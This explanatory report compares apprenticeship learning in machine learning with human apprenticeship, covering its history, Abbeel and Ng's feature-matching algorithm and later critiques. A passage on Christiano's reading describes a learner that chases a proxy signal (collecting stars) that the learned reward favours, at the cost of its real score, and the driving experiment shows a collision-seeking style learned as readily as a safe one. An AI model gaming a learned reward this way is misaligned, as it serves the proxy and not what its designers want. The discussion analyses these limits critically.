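# Apprenticeship learning in machine learning and human apprenticeship: what the shared name covers and what it hides

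## What are apprenticeship learning and human apprenticeship?

Apprenticeship learning is a machine learning technique in which a program computes a way of doing a task from recordings of someone doing it. In human apprenticeship, a newcomer to a trade works among people who already practise it and may in time become one of them. Because the two share a name, readers may assume that what is true of one is true of the other.

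In an example from machine learning, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) describes a program that was given two minutes of driving on a simulated motorway, recorded as 1,200 readings at ten per second. The result was a controller that drove in much the same style. An example of human apprenticeship comes from tailors' shops in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, where the anthropologist Jean Lave did fieldwork in the 1970s. Apprentices there learned to make trousers. Lave (1996), in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice*, writes that they were also learning to make a living, to understand the social divisions of the people they dressed, and to become master tailors.

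### The machine-learning terms

For a car on a three-lane motorway, a state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as which lane the car is in and how far away the nearest other car is. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as steering into the left lane. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. "If the car ahead is less than two lengths away, move left" is part of a policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states the car passes through as somebody drives it, often with the actions included.

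A demonstration is a recording of the expert doing the task, which the algorithm receives as a trajectory. Some authors, such as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstration" only for records that include the actions, and call a record of states alone an "observation". Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs only the states, so by this stricter definition it learns from observations.

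In apprenticeship learning, an "expert" is whoever or whatever produced the trajectories. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) allows a scripted controller or an already trained policy to fill the role, and one of the driving styles that Abbeel and Ng demonstrated was to hit as many other cars as possible. In a trade, by contrast, an expert is someone whom other practitioners recognise as competent.

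A reward function gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is. For the car, a collision might get a large negative number and driving in the right-hand lane a small positive one. Reinforcement learning methods start from a reward function and search, usually by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Such a policy might brake, which slightly lowers the reward now, to avoid a crash ten seconds later.

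Someone has to supply the reward function, and this is hard. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) motivate the subject by asking whether the car should get credit for arriving quickly, safely or cheaply, and in what proportion. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward function for driving well. The aim is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness") but hard to turn into numbers attached to lanes and distances, and in practice engineers often adjust those numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right.

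Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose the recorded car moves back to the right whenever there is room, and drives off the road rather than hit anything. A reward function with a large penalty for collisions and a small bonus for the right-hand lane would fit this behaviour. Many other reward functions would fit it too, which is a persistent difficulty with the method.

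Behavioural cloning treats the record as a set of worked examples, each pairing a state with the action the expert took there. It fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, without using a reward function. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of procedure used to train a program to label photographs.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, contrast the two approaches using a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning might produce "turn right at this junction", which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. An inferred reward function might instead capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way.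 "Why" seems too strong, because the method finds a reward function under which the driving scores well, and the driver's actual reasons may have been different.

### Two senses of "apprenticeship learning"

Authors disagree about how much the term covers. Abbeel and Ng use it broadly, for the task of learning from an expert by any method, and list "learning by watching", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it. Most of the earlier work they include would now be called behavioural cloning. The broad sense is still in use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat apprenticeship learning and imitation learning as two names for one general framework, and choose "imitation learning" because more people use it.

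Other authors reserve the term for methods that involve a reward function. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) gives it as another name for inverse reinforcement learning. Junca and Leiva describe it as a formalism that combines a set of expert demonstrations with an assumption that the expert's unknown cost function belongs to a specified class. (A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.) Gammelli and colleagues apply the name only to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, which they list alongside two other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's paper is usually cited for this narrow sense, although it defines the term in its widest sense.

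From here on, "apprenticeship learning" in the narrow sense means methods that take recordings of an expert's behaviour, infer a reward function under which that behaviour scores well, and train a policy to match the expert. This excludes behavioural cloning. When a point also applies to cloning, this report uses the term "apprenticeship learning in the wide sense".

Two clarifications about the narrow sense are needed. It is not quite the same as inverse reinforcement learning, which is finished once it has a reward function. In apprenticeship learning the reward function is a step on the way to a policy, and it need not even be the right one. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a policy that does about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, while conceding that their algorithm may never recover that reward. (The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of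 features that the designer has chosen in advance.)

Apprenticeship learning here also includes methods that need not choose a single cost function. In Junca and Leiva's statement of the formalism, the algorithm searches for a policy that minimizes the worst shortfall against the expert across every cost function in the class. Such methods count because they still use candidate costs or rewards to compare the policy with the expert.

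Some writers on adult education use "apprenticeship learning" to mean people learning at work, which is referred to here as human apprenticeship. The "learning apprentices" of the 1980s are different from both apprenticeship learning in machine learning and human apprenticeship. They were expert systems that gained rules by observing their users solve problems.

### Human apprenticeship

In human apprenticeship, the newcomer does real work. The Monrovia tailors' shops sold the trousers they made and used each day's takings to buy the next day's cloth. The newcomer works with a master and usually with other apprentices who are further along, and gains standing as well as skill. Lave describes the end point of the tailors' training, and of legal training in the mosque schools of nineteenth-century Egypt, as "becoming a respected, practicing participant" in the trade.

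Lave and Etienne Wenger later built a general account of learning on cases like these, which ranged from midwives to recovering alcoholics. In their account, a community of practice is a group of people who share a practice and its standards and pass them on to newcomers. Legitimate peripheral participation is the newcomer's position in such a group. It is legitimate because the others accept the newcomer's presence, and peripheral because the work, though real, is limited at first and can grow towards full participation. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describes the process as immersion, in which the newcomer absorbs the community's "modes of action and meaning" while becoming a member.

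Their account covers more than traditional apprenticeship. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation theory, warns against equating the two, since many of the groups that fit the account have no formal arrangement between a master and a learner. This report partly adopts that broader view. Its definition of human apprenticeship requires neither a contract nor a single master, but the learner must work in the practice, among people who already practise it.

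Communities of practice have norms. A norm is a shared standard of conduct, and it differs from a common habit in that others may criticise or punish anyone who breaches it. If every driver on a road keeps to the right, they may do so because the surface is smoother there or because other drivers hoot at anyone who strays. There is a norm only in the second case, but two minutes of traffic in which nobody strays might look the same in both.

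Finally, membership is recognised standing in a community of practice, with rights, duties and some say over the standards. Being skilled does not automatically make someone a member. Someone who learned to sew alone at home might make trousers as good as any in Monrovia, but the tailors there might not regard them as a fellow tailor.

### Four features to examine

Set beside a recording and an algorithm, human apprenticeship commonly has four further features.

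1. A demonstrator who means to teach. A person who is showing someone how to do a thing can slow down, exaggerate, or pick an instructive case. The driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator was certainly driving for the algorithm's benefit, but the algorithm makes no use of that fact: its mathematics treats the expert as someone simply trying to drive well by their own lights.

2. Correction of the learner's attempts. A correction is a response to something the learner has done, and it shows what was wrong or what to do instead. A recording made in advance cannot contain one. Machine learning can add it, however, and Gammelli and colleagues describe methods in which the expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own policy has got into.

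3. A community with standards. In a trade there are other practitioners besides the master, and they may think that the master does some things badly. The trajectories of one driver mix the norms of the road with that driver's quirks.

4. Membership. The apprentice may become a person to whom the standards apply and who can take part in changing them. A trained policy does not acquire a standing of this kind by matching an expert.

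These features don't always occur together. A driving instructor with one pupil gives plenty of correction, but the pupil has no real community of practice. The four features may not matter equally, either. Lave doubts the importance of the first, arguing that teaching is "neither necessary nor sufficient to produce learning". In the tailors' shops, the masters mattered mainly as living examples of what the apprentices were becoming. If Lave's strong claim is right, apprenticeship learning may lose little by having no deliberate teaching but a lot by having no shop.

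### Why the comparison matters

Some proposals for teaching machines what people value use demonstrations, extending the argument about driving. People act on values they cannot write down as a formula, so perhaps a machine could infer the formula from what they do. Stuart Russell, who first posed the inverse problem in 1998, has suggested that machines might observe people to work out their ethical values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, calls reasoning about people's values "perhaps the most human problem of all" and presents inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning as steps towards solving it.

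This work now extends to language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the alignment of such models as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward has to come from human data. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward function from 4,000 example answers, using eight measured properties of an answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They then trained a small language model on it. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 85.8% of comparisons when the model had first learned to copy the examples, 79.0% when it had only copied them, and 72.1% when it was trained on the inferred reward alone.

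These gains are useful, but the set-up is very different from a tailor's apprenticeship. Despite the paper's title, the example answers came from another language model, GPT-5.1, writing for adults and for children, and the judge was also a language model. A reward inferred from behaviour also may not amount to a value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to specific human values or ethical principles.

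Abbeel and Ng introduced their technique by noting that, when teaching a young adult to drive, it is much easier and more natural to demonstrate than to state the reward function. The young adult then practises with an instructor who may reach for the brake, among other drivers who object to bad driving, and finally takes a test to get a licence. How much a new driver learns from watching, and how much from these other experiences, bears directly on what a machine could learn about people's values from demonstrations alone.

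## Where did machine learning get the word?

The name "apprenticeship learning" is about twenty years older than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In 1985, two groups of researchers described programs they called learning apprentices. One program observed physicians diagnosing patients, and the other helped engineers design circuits. Both groups used "apprentice" to mean more than something that watches an expert.

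Both programs were meant to solve a problem with expert systems, which reasoned from a large store of rules, such as which symptoms point to which disease. Those rules had to come from specialists, usually through long interviews, and specialists often could not say what they knew. Clancey (1992), in *Representations of Knowing*, quotes a 1982 book on tutoring programs for the view that much expertise of this kind "has never been articulated". A program that learned on the job might avoid this problem, since specialists could demonstrate knowledge they could not put into words. Abbeel and Ng later had the same trouble with driving.

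### Learning on the job, 1985 to 1987

David Wilkins, William Clancey and Bruce Buchanan built ODYSSEUS to learn medical diagnosis. In their 1985 account, a human apprentice learns by watching masters and by solving problems under their supervision. ODYSSEUS began with watching. Each time the physician took an action, such as asking the patient a question, the program tried to justify it using its existing knowledge.

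Wilkins's doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems*, describes how the program ODYSSEUS used an explicit account of how diagnosis works in general to learn facts particular to medicine. Suppose a physician who suspects meningitis asks whether the patient lives in a crowded dormitory. The program has the general strategy of testing the leading suspicion, but no rule connecting crowding with meningitis, so it cannot justify the question. ODYSSEUS learned from such failures by proposing a new rule to fill the gap and asking the specialist to validate it.

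This procedure works only if the program's proposals include the right rule. A specialist can reject bad proposals, but checking them does not supply a rule the program never proposed.

Wilkins found a further problem, which the thesis calls a "sociopathic" knowledge base. Each rule in it looks good by itself, but a subset of the rules would perform better than the full set. A specialist could therefore be right to approve each rule and still end up with a worse program.

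Wilkins also used the technique in reverse, to teach students the expertise in the knowledge base. The program can try to explain a student's questions as it does a physician's, but a question it cannot justify may point to a gap in the student's knowledge rather than in the knowledge base.

In 1985, Tom Mitchell, Sridhar Mahadevan and Louis Steinberg also described LEAP, a program that advised an engineer on how to build each part of a digital circuit. The engineer could accept the advice or override it, and every override became a training example. LEAP had no separate training mode and gained rules while the engineer worked on the design.

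LEAP could learn a general rule from a single override. Suppose part of a circuit must output 1 when at least one of the inputs *a* and *b* is 1 and at least one of *c* and *d* is 1. The engineer rejects the program's suggestion and uses three NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0. One gate takes *a* and *b*, another takes *c* and *d*, and the third takes the outputs of those two. Boolean logic is enough to prove that this works, whatever the four inputs stand for. LEAP could therefore apply the rule to every function of that form, whereas a plain recording would have given it only one circuit.

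Most trades have no theory as exact as Boolean logic. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987), in *DISCIPLE-1*, chose one such trade, loudspeaker manufacturing, and made up for the missing theory by having the program question its user. DISCIPLE looked for an explanation of an example the user had given, used the explanation to generate similar cases, and asked the user about them. For instance, if the user had glued a part to the frame, the program might generalise that any two parts can be glued, propose gluing two that get hot, and use the user's rejection to restrict the rule. Kodratoff and Tecuci argue that over-generalising is harmless in these conditions, and even necessary. It would not be harmless in a program that learned only from recordings, because no user would be there to reject its wrong proposals.

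Specialists therefore corrected all three programs in some way, by validating a rule, overriding advice or answering a question. They didn't have to intend to teach, since LEAP's engineer only wanted a working circuit. "Apprentice" was still a generous word for these programs, because they learned from individual specialists, with no wider group of practitioners to object to a specialist's bad habits, and none of them was on the way to becoming a physician or an engineer.

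### Clancey and Wenger change fields

Two researchers with backgrounds in AI went on to work close to the anthropology of apprenticeship. Clancey's biography, *William J. Clancey*, gives 1987 to 1997 as the years spent at the Institute for Research on Learning, in California. Lave and Wenger were also associated with the institute. (Its initials, IRL, are also the usual abbreviation for inverse reinforcement learning, which is a coincidence.)

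Wenger had come from research on machines that teach. His 1987 book, *Artificial intelligence and tutoring systems*, surveyed teaching programs, including Clancey's GUIDON, and developed a framework for thinking about any intelligent system that has to communicate its knowledge. John Seely Brown, an editor of the 1982 book on tutoring programs, co-wrote the introduction.

By 1992 Clancey had rejected the idea that human knowledge consists of stored facts and rules. The builders of MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases, had believed this and concluded that a large enough store could reproduce human abilities. Clancey now thought that the rules in an expert system describe what an expert does but don't correspond to structures stored in the expert's head, and that learning isn't a matter of adding to the store "like putting tools in a shed". He was defending cognitive apprenticeship,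 a way of teaching school subjects that borrows from human apprenticeship. He named Wenger and Brown among the researchers whose understanding of cognition had changed greatly.

If Clancey's later view is right, ODYSSEUS may have been looking for stored rules that often didn't exist. A physician can justify a question about dormitories even if no stored rule produced it, because the physician may construct the justification when asked for one.

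The dates and affiliations in these careers don't establish that the computer scientists' idea of an apprentice and the anthropologists' idea have a common origin. ODYSSEUS was already two years old when Clancey moved, and working at the same institute is weak evidence that ideas passed in either direction.

### How the meaning narrowed

Meanwhile, the term was losing part of its meaning in machine learning, as Wilkins's own publications show. The 1985 account of human apprentices included both watching and supervised practice. The thesis, dated to 1987 in *Knowledge base refinement using apprenticeship learning techniques* (Wilkins, 1989), defines apprenticeship learning as "a form of learning by watching", in which the learning is a by-product of explaining what somebody did. The thesis abstract still calls apprenticeship the most powerful method human experts have for refining and debugging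 their expertise.

By 1994 the description of human apprenticeship had narrowed too. Donoho and Wilkins (1994), in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement*, describe it as a method by which a student refines knowledge "simply by observing and analyzing" an expert's steps, leaving out supervised practice. They ask what extra information a program can get from the order of those steps, which is a natural question if the program has only a record of them. These descriptions come from abstracts, which authors compress, so they are better evidence of how researchers used the term than of what they believed about medical training.

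The connection to reward functions came later, in 2000, when *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggested that inverse reinforcement learning "may be useful for apprenticeship learning to acquire skilled behavior". Apprenticeship learning was the goal, and inferring a reward function was one possible means to it. Four years later Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on that suggestion, and their list of other names for apprenticeship learning included "learning by watching". Wilkins's thesis had used the same phrase for a broader category, in which apprenticeship learning was the kind that involved building explanations. The overlap in wording does not show that Abbeel and Ng took the term from Wilkins.

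The test of success had also changed. ODYSSEUS had to find the physician's actual reason, because the rule behind it went into the knowledge base. Abbeel and Ng needed only a policy that performed about as well as the expert, so their method could succeed even if it missed the expert's reasons. Anyone who wants to learn those reasons still faces the problem Wilkins did.

### Who counts as the expert in 2026?

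Usage is still unsettled in 2026. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) presents apprenticeship learning as one approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the relation suggested in 2000. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) counts behavioural cloning as an early form of apprenticeship learning, so its use of the term does not imply a reward function.

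The older sense survives, but not always under the same name. *TellOnce* (2026) describes software that turns a user's corrections into reusable rules, much as LEAP did, but does not call the software an apprentice. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses the word for an AI agent that observes a professional, receives corrections and gains autonomy one skill at a time, with a person authorising each step.

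Researchers have also loosened the idea of an expert. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026) keep a fairly traditional one in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was written about a decade before it was posted. They imagine having a few recordings from an expert driver and many more from drivers of unknown quality, and note that judging the unknown drivers would take an expert. Two recent North Carolina State University studies of students using tutoring software don't need an expert to judge the students.

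In the first study, *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2025), Islam, Yang and colleagues recorded 221 undergraduates learning probability. For ten of twelve training problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, work through it with the software or study a worked example. The researchers then sorted the students into low, medium and high groups by their scores on tests taken before and after the training. The 89 students who moved up a group, or stayed in the high one, became the "experts".

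These experts were beginners in probability. Their supposed expertise was in choosing how to study, and the evidence for it was a test score. No teacher or fellow student judged their choices. Test scores are a reasonable way to find useful data, but they don't reliably identify good decisions. A student who works hard, or who would have learned probability under any arrangement, can improve despite choosing badly, and the algorithm will still treat those choices as near-optimal.

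Islam and colleagues tested their method by predicting the choices students made in later semesters. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, it averaged 0.879, against 0.523 for behavioural cloning. That is a large difference, but the test did not measure whether following those choices would help anyone learn.

The other study, part of Islam's dissertation, comes closer to answering that question. Islam trained a policy on the decisions of 244 students and tried it in a class of 104 undergraduates divided between three versions of the tutor. Students again made their own choices, and the policy intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. Students with this policy did significantly better on the final test than those using a version called "Expert", which assigned the same kinds of activity without adapting to the student. After adjustment for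 earlier scores, they also did better than students in the third version, where a reinforcement learning policy trained on 2,716 students could override their choices. The policy trained on 244 students intervened less than half as often.

In these results, "expert" refers both to the students whose decisions were worth copying and to a version of the tutor built from activities that teaching specialists had designed. The "Expert" version gave no adaptive guidance, which a human teacher would have given, so the classroom result does not show that students know better than their teachers how to study. Still, the roles are very different from those of 1985. Islam calls the learning program "the apprentice", but it learned from students and was used in the classroom to overrule them.

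## How does apprenticeship learning work?

Besides recordings of an expert, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm needs its designer to supply a list of features to measure, a model of what each action does to the world, and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any reward function. Only the reward function is missing, so the algorithm guesses one, trains a policy on it, compares that policy with the expert, and guesses again.

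### From driving to numbers

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state. In the driving simulator, one feature was 1 whenever the car was in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's true reward for a state *s* is a weighted sum of *k* such features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is the weight the expert gives it, positive if the feature is desirable and negative if it is something to avoid. The algorithm has no access to these weights, but Abbeel and Ng limit their scale by requiring their absolute values to add up to at most 1.

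To compare policies, the algorithm computes the feature expectations of each one. It adds up each feature over a run, giving later moments less weight, and averages the totals over many runs. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, being in the right-hand lane counts 1 at the first step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that, so a car that never left the lane would score 10. The result, written μ, is a list of *k* numbers. The algorithm computes the expert's list in the same way, by averaging over the recordings.

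Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, written w·μ. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal reward, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations are only close, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in reward:

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖

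The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The length of w is at most 1, so if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its total reward also lies within ε of the expert's. The algorithm can therefore guarantee near-expert performance without determining what the expert cares about.

The guarantee covers only what the features measure. If a driver also cares about cyclists and no feature records them, a policy could match the driver on every feature and still pass cyclists too closely. Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) consider it unrealistic to expect designers to know the features precisely, and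 they find that even the features' scales have to be right. The inequality suggests why. If the designer records a feature at a tenth of its proper size, its true weight has to be ten times larger to compensate, which makes the guarantee correspondingly looser.

### The search

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
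3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, compute its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is inverse reinforcement learning, since it produces a reward function under which the expert scores well. Step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

When the search stops, at least one of the policies found performs no more than ε worse than the expert under any given set of weights. But the policy that does well may differ from one set of weights to another, so no single policy is guaranteed to be good enough. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, or the algorithm can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The algorithm sets each policy's probability of being drawn so that the mixture's feature expectations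 are as close as possible to the expert's.

A simpler version, the projection method, replaces step 2. It keeps a running mixture of the policies found so far and sets the reward weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's. After training a new policy on those weights, it moves the mixture's feature expectations along the line towards the new policy's, to the point nearest the expert's.

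### An example with two features

Suppose the only features are the fractions of the drive spent in the right-hand lane and in the middle lane. Three policies are available. Policy A always keeps to the right-hand lane, so its feature expectations are (1, 0). Policy B always keeps to the middle lane, which gives (0, 1), and policy C always keeps to the left-hand lane, which gives (0, 0). The expert spends 60% of the drive in the right-hand lane and 40% in the middle lane, which gives (0.6, 0.4). The projection method starts from policy C.

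| Round | Current mixture | Weights | Distance to expert | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.721 | A |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | B |
| 3 | (0.424, 0.294) | (0.176, 0.106) | 0.206 | A |
| 4 | (0.521, 0.245) | (0.079, 0.155) | 0.175 | B |

In round 1 the mixture is C alone, so the weights equal the expert's feature expectations. With these weights, A earns 0.6, B earns 0.4 and C earns 0, so the reinforcement learning step returns A. The point nearest the expert on the line from C to A is (0.6, 0), which means using A for 60% of drives and C for the rest. The right-hand lane now matches exactly and only the middle lane falls short, so in round 2 the weight on the right-hand lane is zero and the reinforcement learning step returns B. By round 3 the mixture uses A on about 42% of drives, B on 29% and C on 28%.

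The mixture gets steadily closer to the expert, but the weights don't settle on values the expert might hold. They favour the right-hand lane, then ignore it, then favour it again, then favour the middle. They also shrink, because they measure only the remaining gap. None of the four rows has equal weights, yet the expert must value the two lanes equally if the expert's 60–40 split is optimal among these policies, since otherwise A or B alone would earn more.

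The original, maximum-margin version would finish sooner here. Once it has found A and B, it can mix them 60–40 and match the expert perfectly on both features. It would do this even though the last reward function it tried would have given credit only for the middle lane, scoring B at 1 and the expert at 0.4.

The mixture can match the expert perfectly on the features and still behave differently. The expert changes lanes during a drive, while the mixture picks a lane at the start and stays there. A passenger would notice, but the algorithm would not unless the designer had included a feature for changing lanes.

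### How many demonstrations does it take?

So far the example has assumed exact knowledge of the expert's feature expectations. In practice the algorithm estimates them from *m* recorded trajectories, and a small sample may mislead it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the final policy falls short of the expert by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% risk of failure and an ε of 1, the bound is about 12,000 trajectories. This ε is a tenth of the largest total reward possible with that discount factor, and halving it would quadruple the bound. The formula doesn't include the number of possible states or the complexity of the expert's policy, so a task can become much larger without needing more demonstrations, provided a short list of features still describes what matters in it.

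In Abbeel and Ng's first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. There was one feature per region, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 100,000 trajectories at the same relative tolerance, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few. Simpler methods needed far more trajectories, including one that copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere.

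The two results are compatible because the bound gives a number that is always sufficient, even with an unlucky sample or a difficult problem. The grid was also a favourable case. Its expert was an optimal policy computed from the true reward, that reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm had the correct probabilities for every move. Few human experts would act optimally, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not require them to.

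### Five ways to drive

The driving experiment used a human demonstrator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. The controller could steer into any of the three lanes or onto either verge. Fifteen features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane.

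One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and then favored lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Two other styles kept to the right-hand side, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to the road to hit them. The last style kept to the middle lane and ignored other traffic. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations for each style, and a person then inspected the resulting policies and chose one.

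Abbeel and Ng report these collision figures. The first two columns of numbers are roughly the share of driving time spent in contact with another car.

| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

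Nothing in the method favours good driving over bad. The algorithm learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them, and the nasty controller spent slightly more time in collisions than its demonstrator did. If a new driver copied the nasty style, an instructor or the police would soon intervene, but the only comparable check in this experiment was the person choosing among the policies at the end.

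These results are less precise than those from the grid. No true reward function existed for any of the five styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how well the controllers did by the demonstrator's standards. They report that each controller qualitatively reproduced its style, but the match was not always close. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there.

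Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. They also say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and the collision weights do look like a plausible summary of what each driver wanted. The lane weights are harder to read this way. In the middle-lane style, for example, the driver never entered the left-hand or right-hand lane, yet the left-hand lane had a weight of −0.277 and the right-hand lane had a weight of −0.510. Nothing in the recording suggests that this driver disliked the right-hand lane almost twice as much. The weights point from the best mixture of earlier policies towards the expert, so the difference probably reflects where those policies had been driving.

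Researchers later applied the approach to real machines, including helicopters. Lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method describe a four-legged robot that learned to cross rough ground using a reward function with 25 features. The teacher marked the best path for the body and then labeled about 20 good footholds, which was much simpler than demonstrating every footstep in full.

### A reward function or a classifier?

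In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano interprets the algorithm differently. He reads step 2 as training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to distinguish the expert from any policy found so far. Step 4 then searches for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the expert, and the search ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the two categories.

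The mathematics supports this reading, because step 2, as Abbeel and Ng point out, is the same calculation used to train a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, with the expert labelled +1 and the learner's policies labelled −1. Christiano thinks both names are reasonable, since the classifier is supposed to move towards a reward function for successful, human-like performance. He uses "classifier" because it is less loaded.

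The choice of name matters most when the learner cannot do everything the expert does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn how. Collecting a star is then an excellent sign that the player is human. If the algorithm rewards it, the program may spend the game chasing stars and finish with very few points, even though it could have scored as highly as the human. The rule "stars mean human" is correct as a classifier but is a bad reward function for someone who wants a high score. Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the next classifier has to rely on something else.

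Christiano's post also says that the method can never do better than the expert and will copy every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can detect. Syed and Schapire (2007) had made a similar criticism in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, where they wrote that the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". This is true of a mixture that matches the expert, but not necessarily of a policy picked by hand. In the lane example, if only the right-hand lane mattered, policy A would earn 1 against the expert's 0.6.

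Matching the expert can even require the algorithm to reject an improvement. Suppose the two features in the example were speed and distance from other cars, both desirable, and a fourth policy scored (0.9, 0.9) while the expert still scored (0.6, 0.4). Starting from C, the projection method finds the new policy immediately and moves the mixture to (0.5, 0.5). The mixture now keeps further from other cars than the expert does, so the next weights are (0.1, −0.1), which penalise keeping a safe distance.

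Syed and Schapire avoid this by having the designer state in advance which features are good and which are bad. They treat learning as a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses non-negative weights that make the policy look as poor as possible compared with the expert. After each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags behind the expert. A learner that beats the expert on every feature is not pushed back to the expert's level.

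They tested both methods on a simulated motorway, using a "bad" expert who drove slowly, hit cars and left the road. The projection method reproduced this driver exactly, at 2.23 collisions per second. Their own method drove at medium speed without hitting a car or leaving the road, and it did the same when run with no expert at all. On these measures, the bad demonstration contributed nothing. The improvement came from the designer, who had already specified that speed was good and collisions were bad.

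### Maximum entropy and adversarial imitation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ambiguity in feature matching. Many different mixtures of policies can have the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no principled reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. In information theory this is the distribution with maximum entropy. When actions have predictable results, it has a simple form:

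P(path) is proportional to exp(w·f(path))

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route that is better by one unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. An expert can therefore take a second-best route now and then without contradicting the model. The algorithm looks for the weights that maximise the probability of the recorded paths. At each step it adjusts the weights according to the difference between the expert's feature totals and the learner's, the same kind of difference that the projection method uses. When the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies again, but the weights are now part of a model whose predictions other researchers can check.

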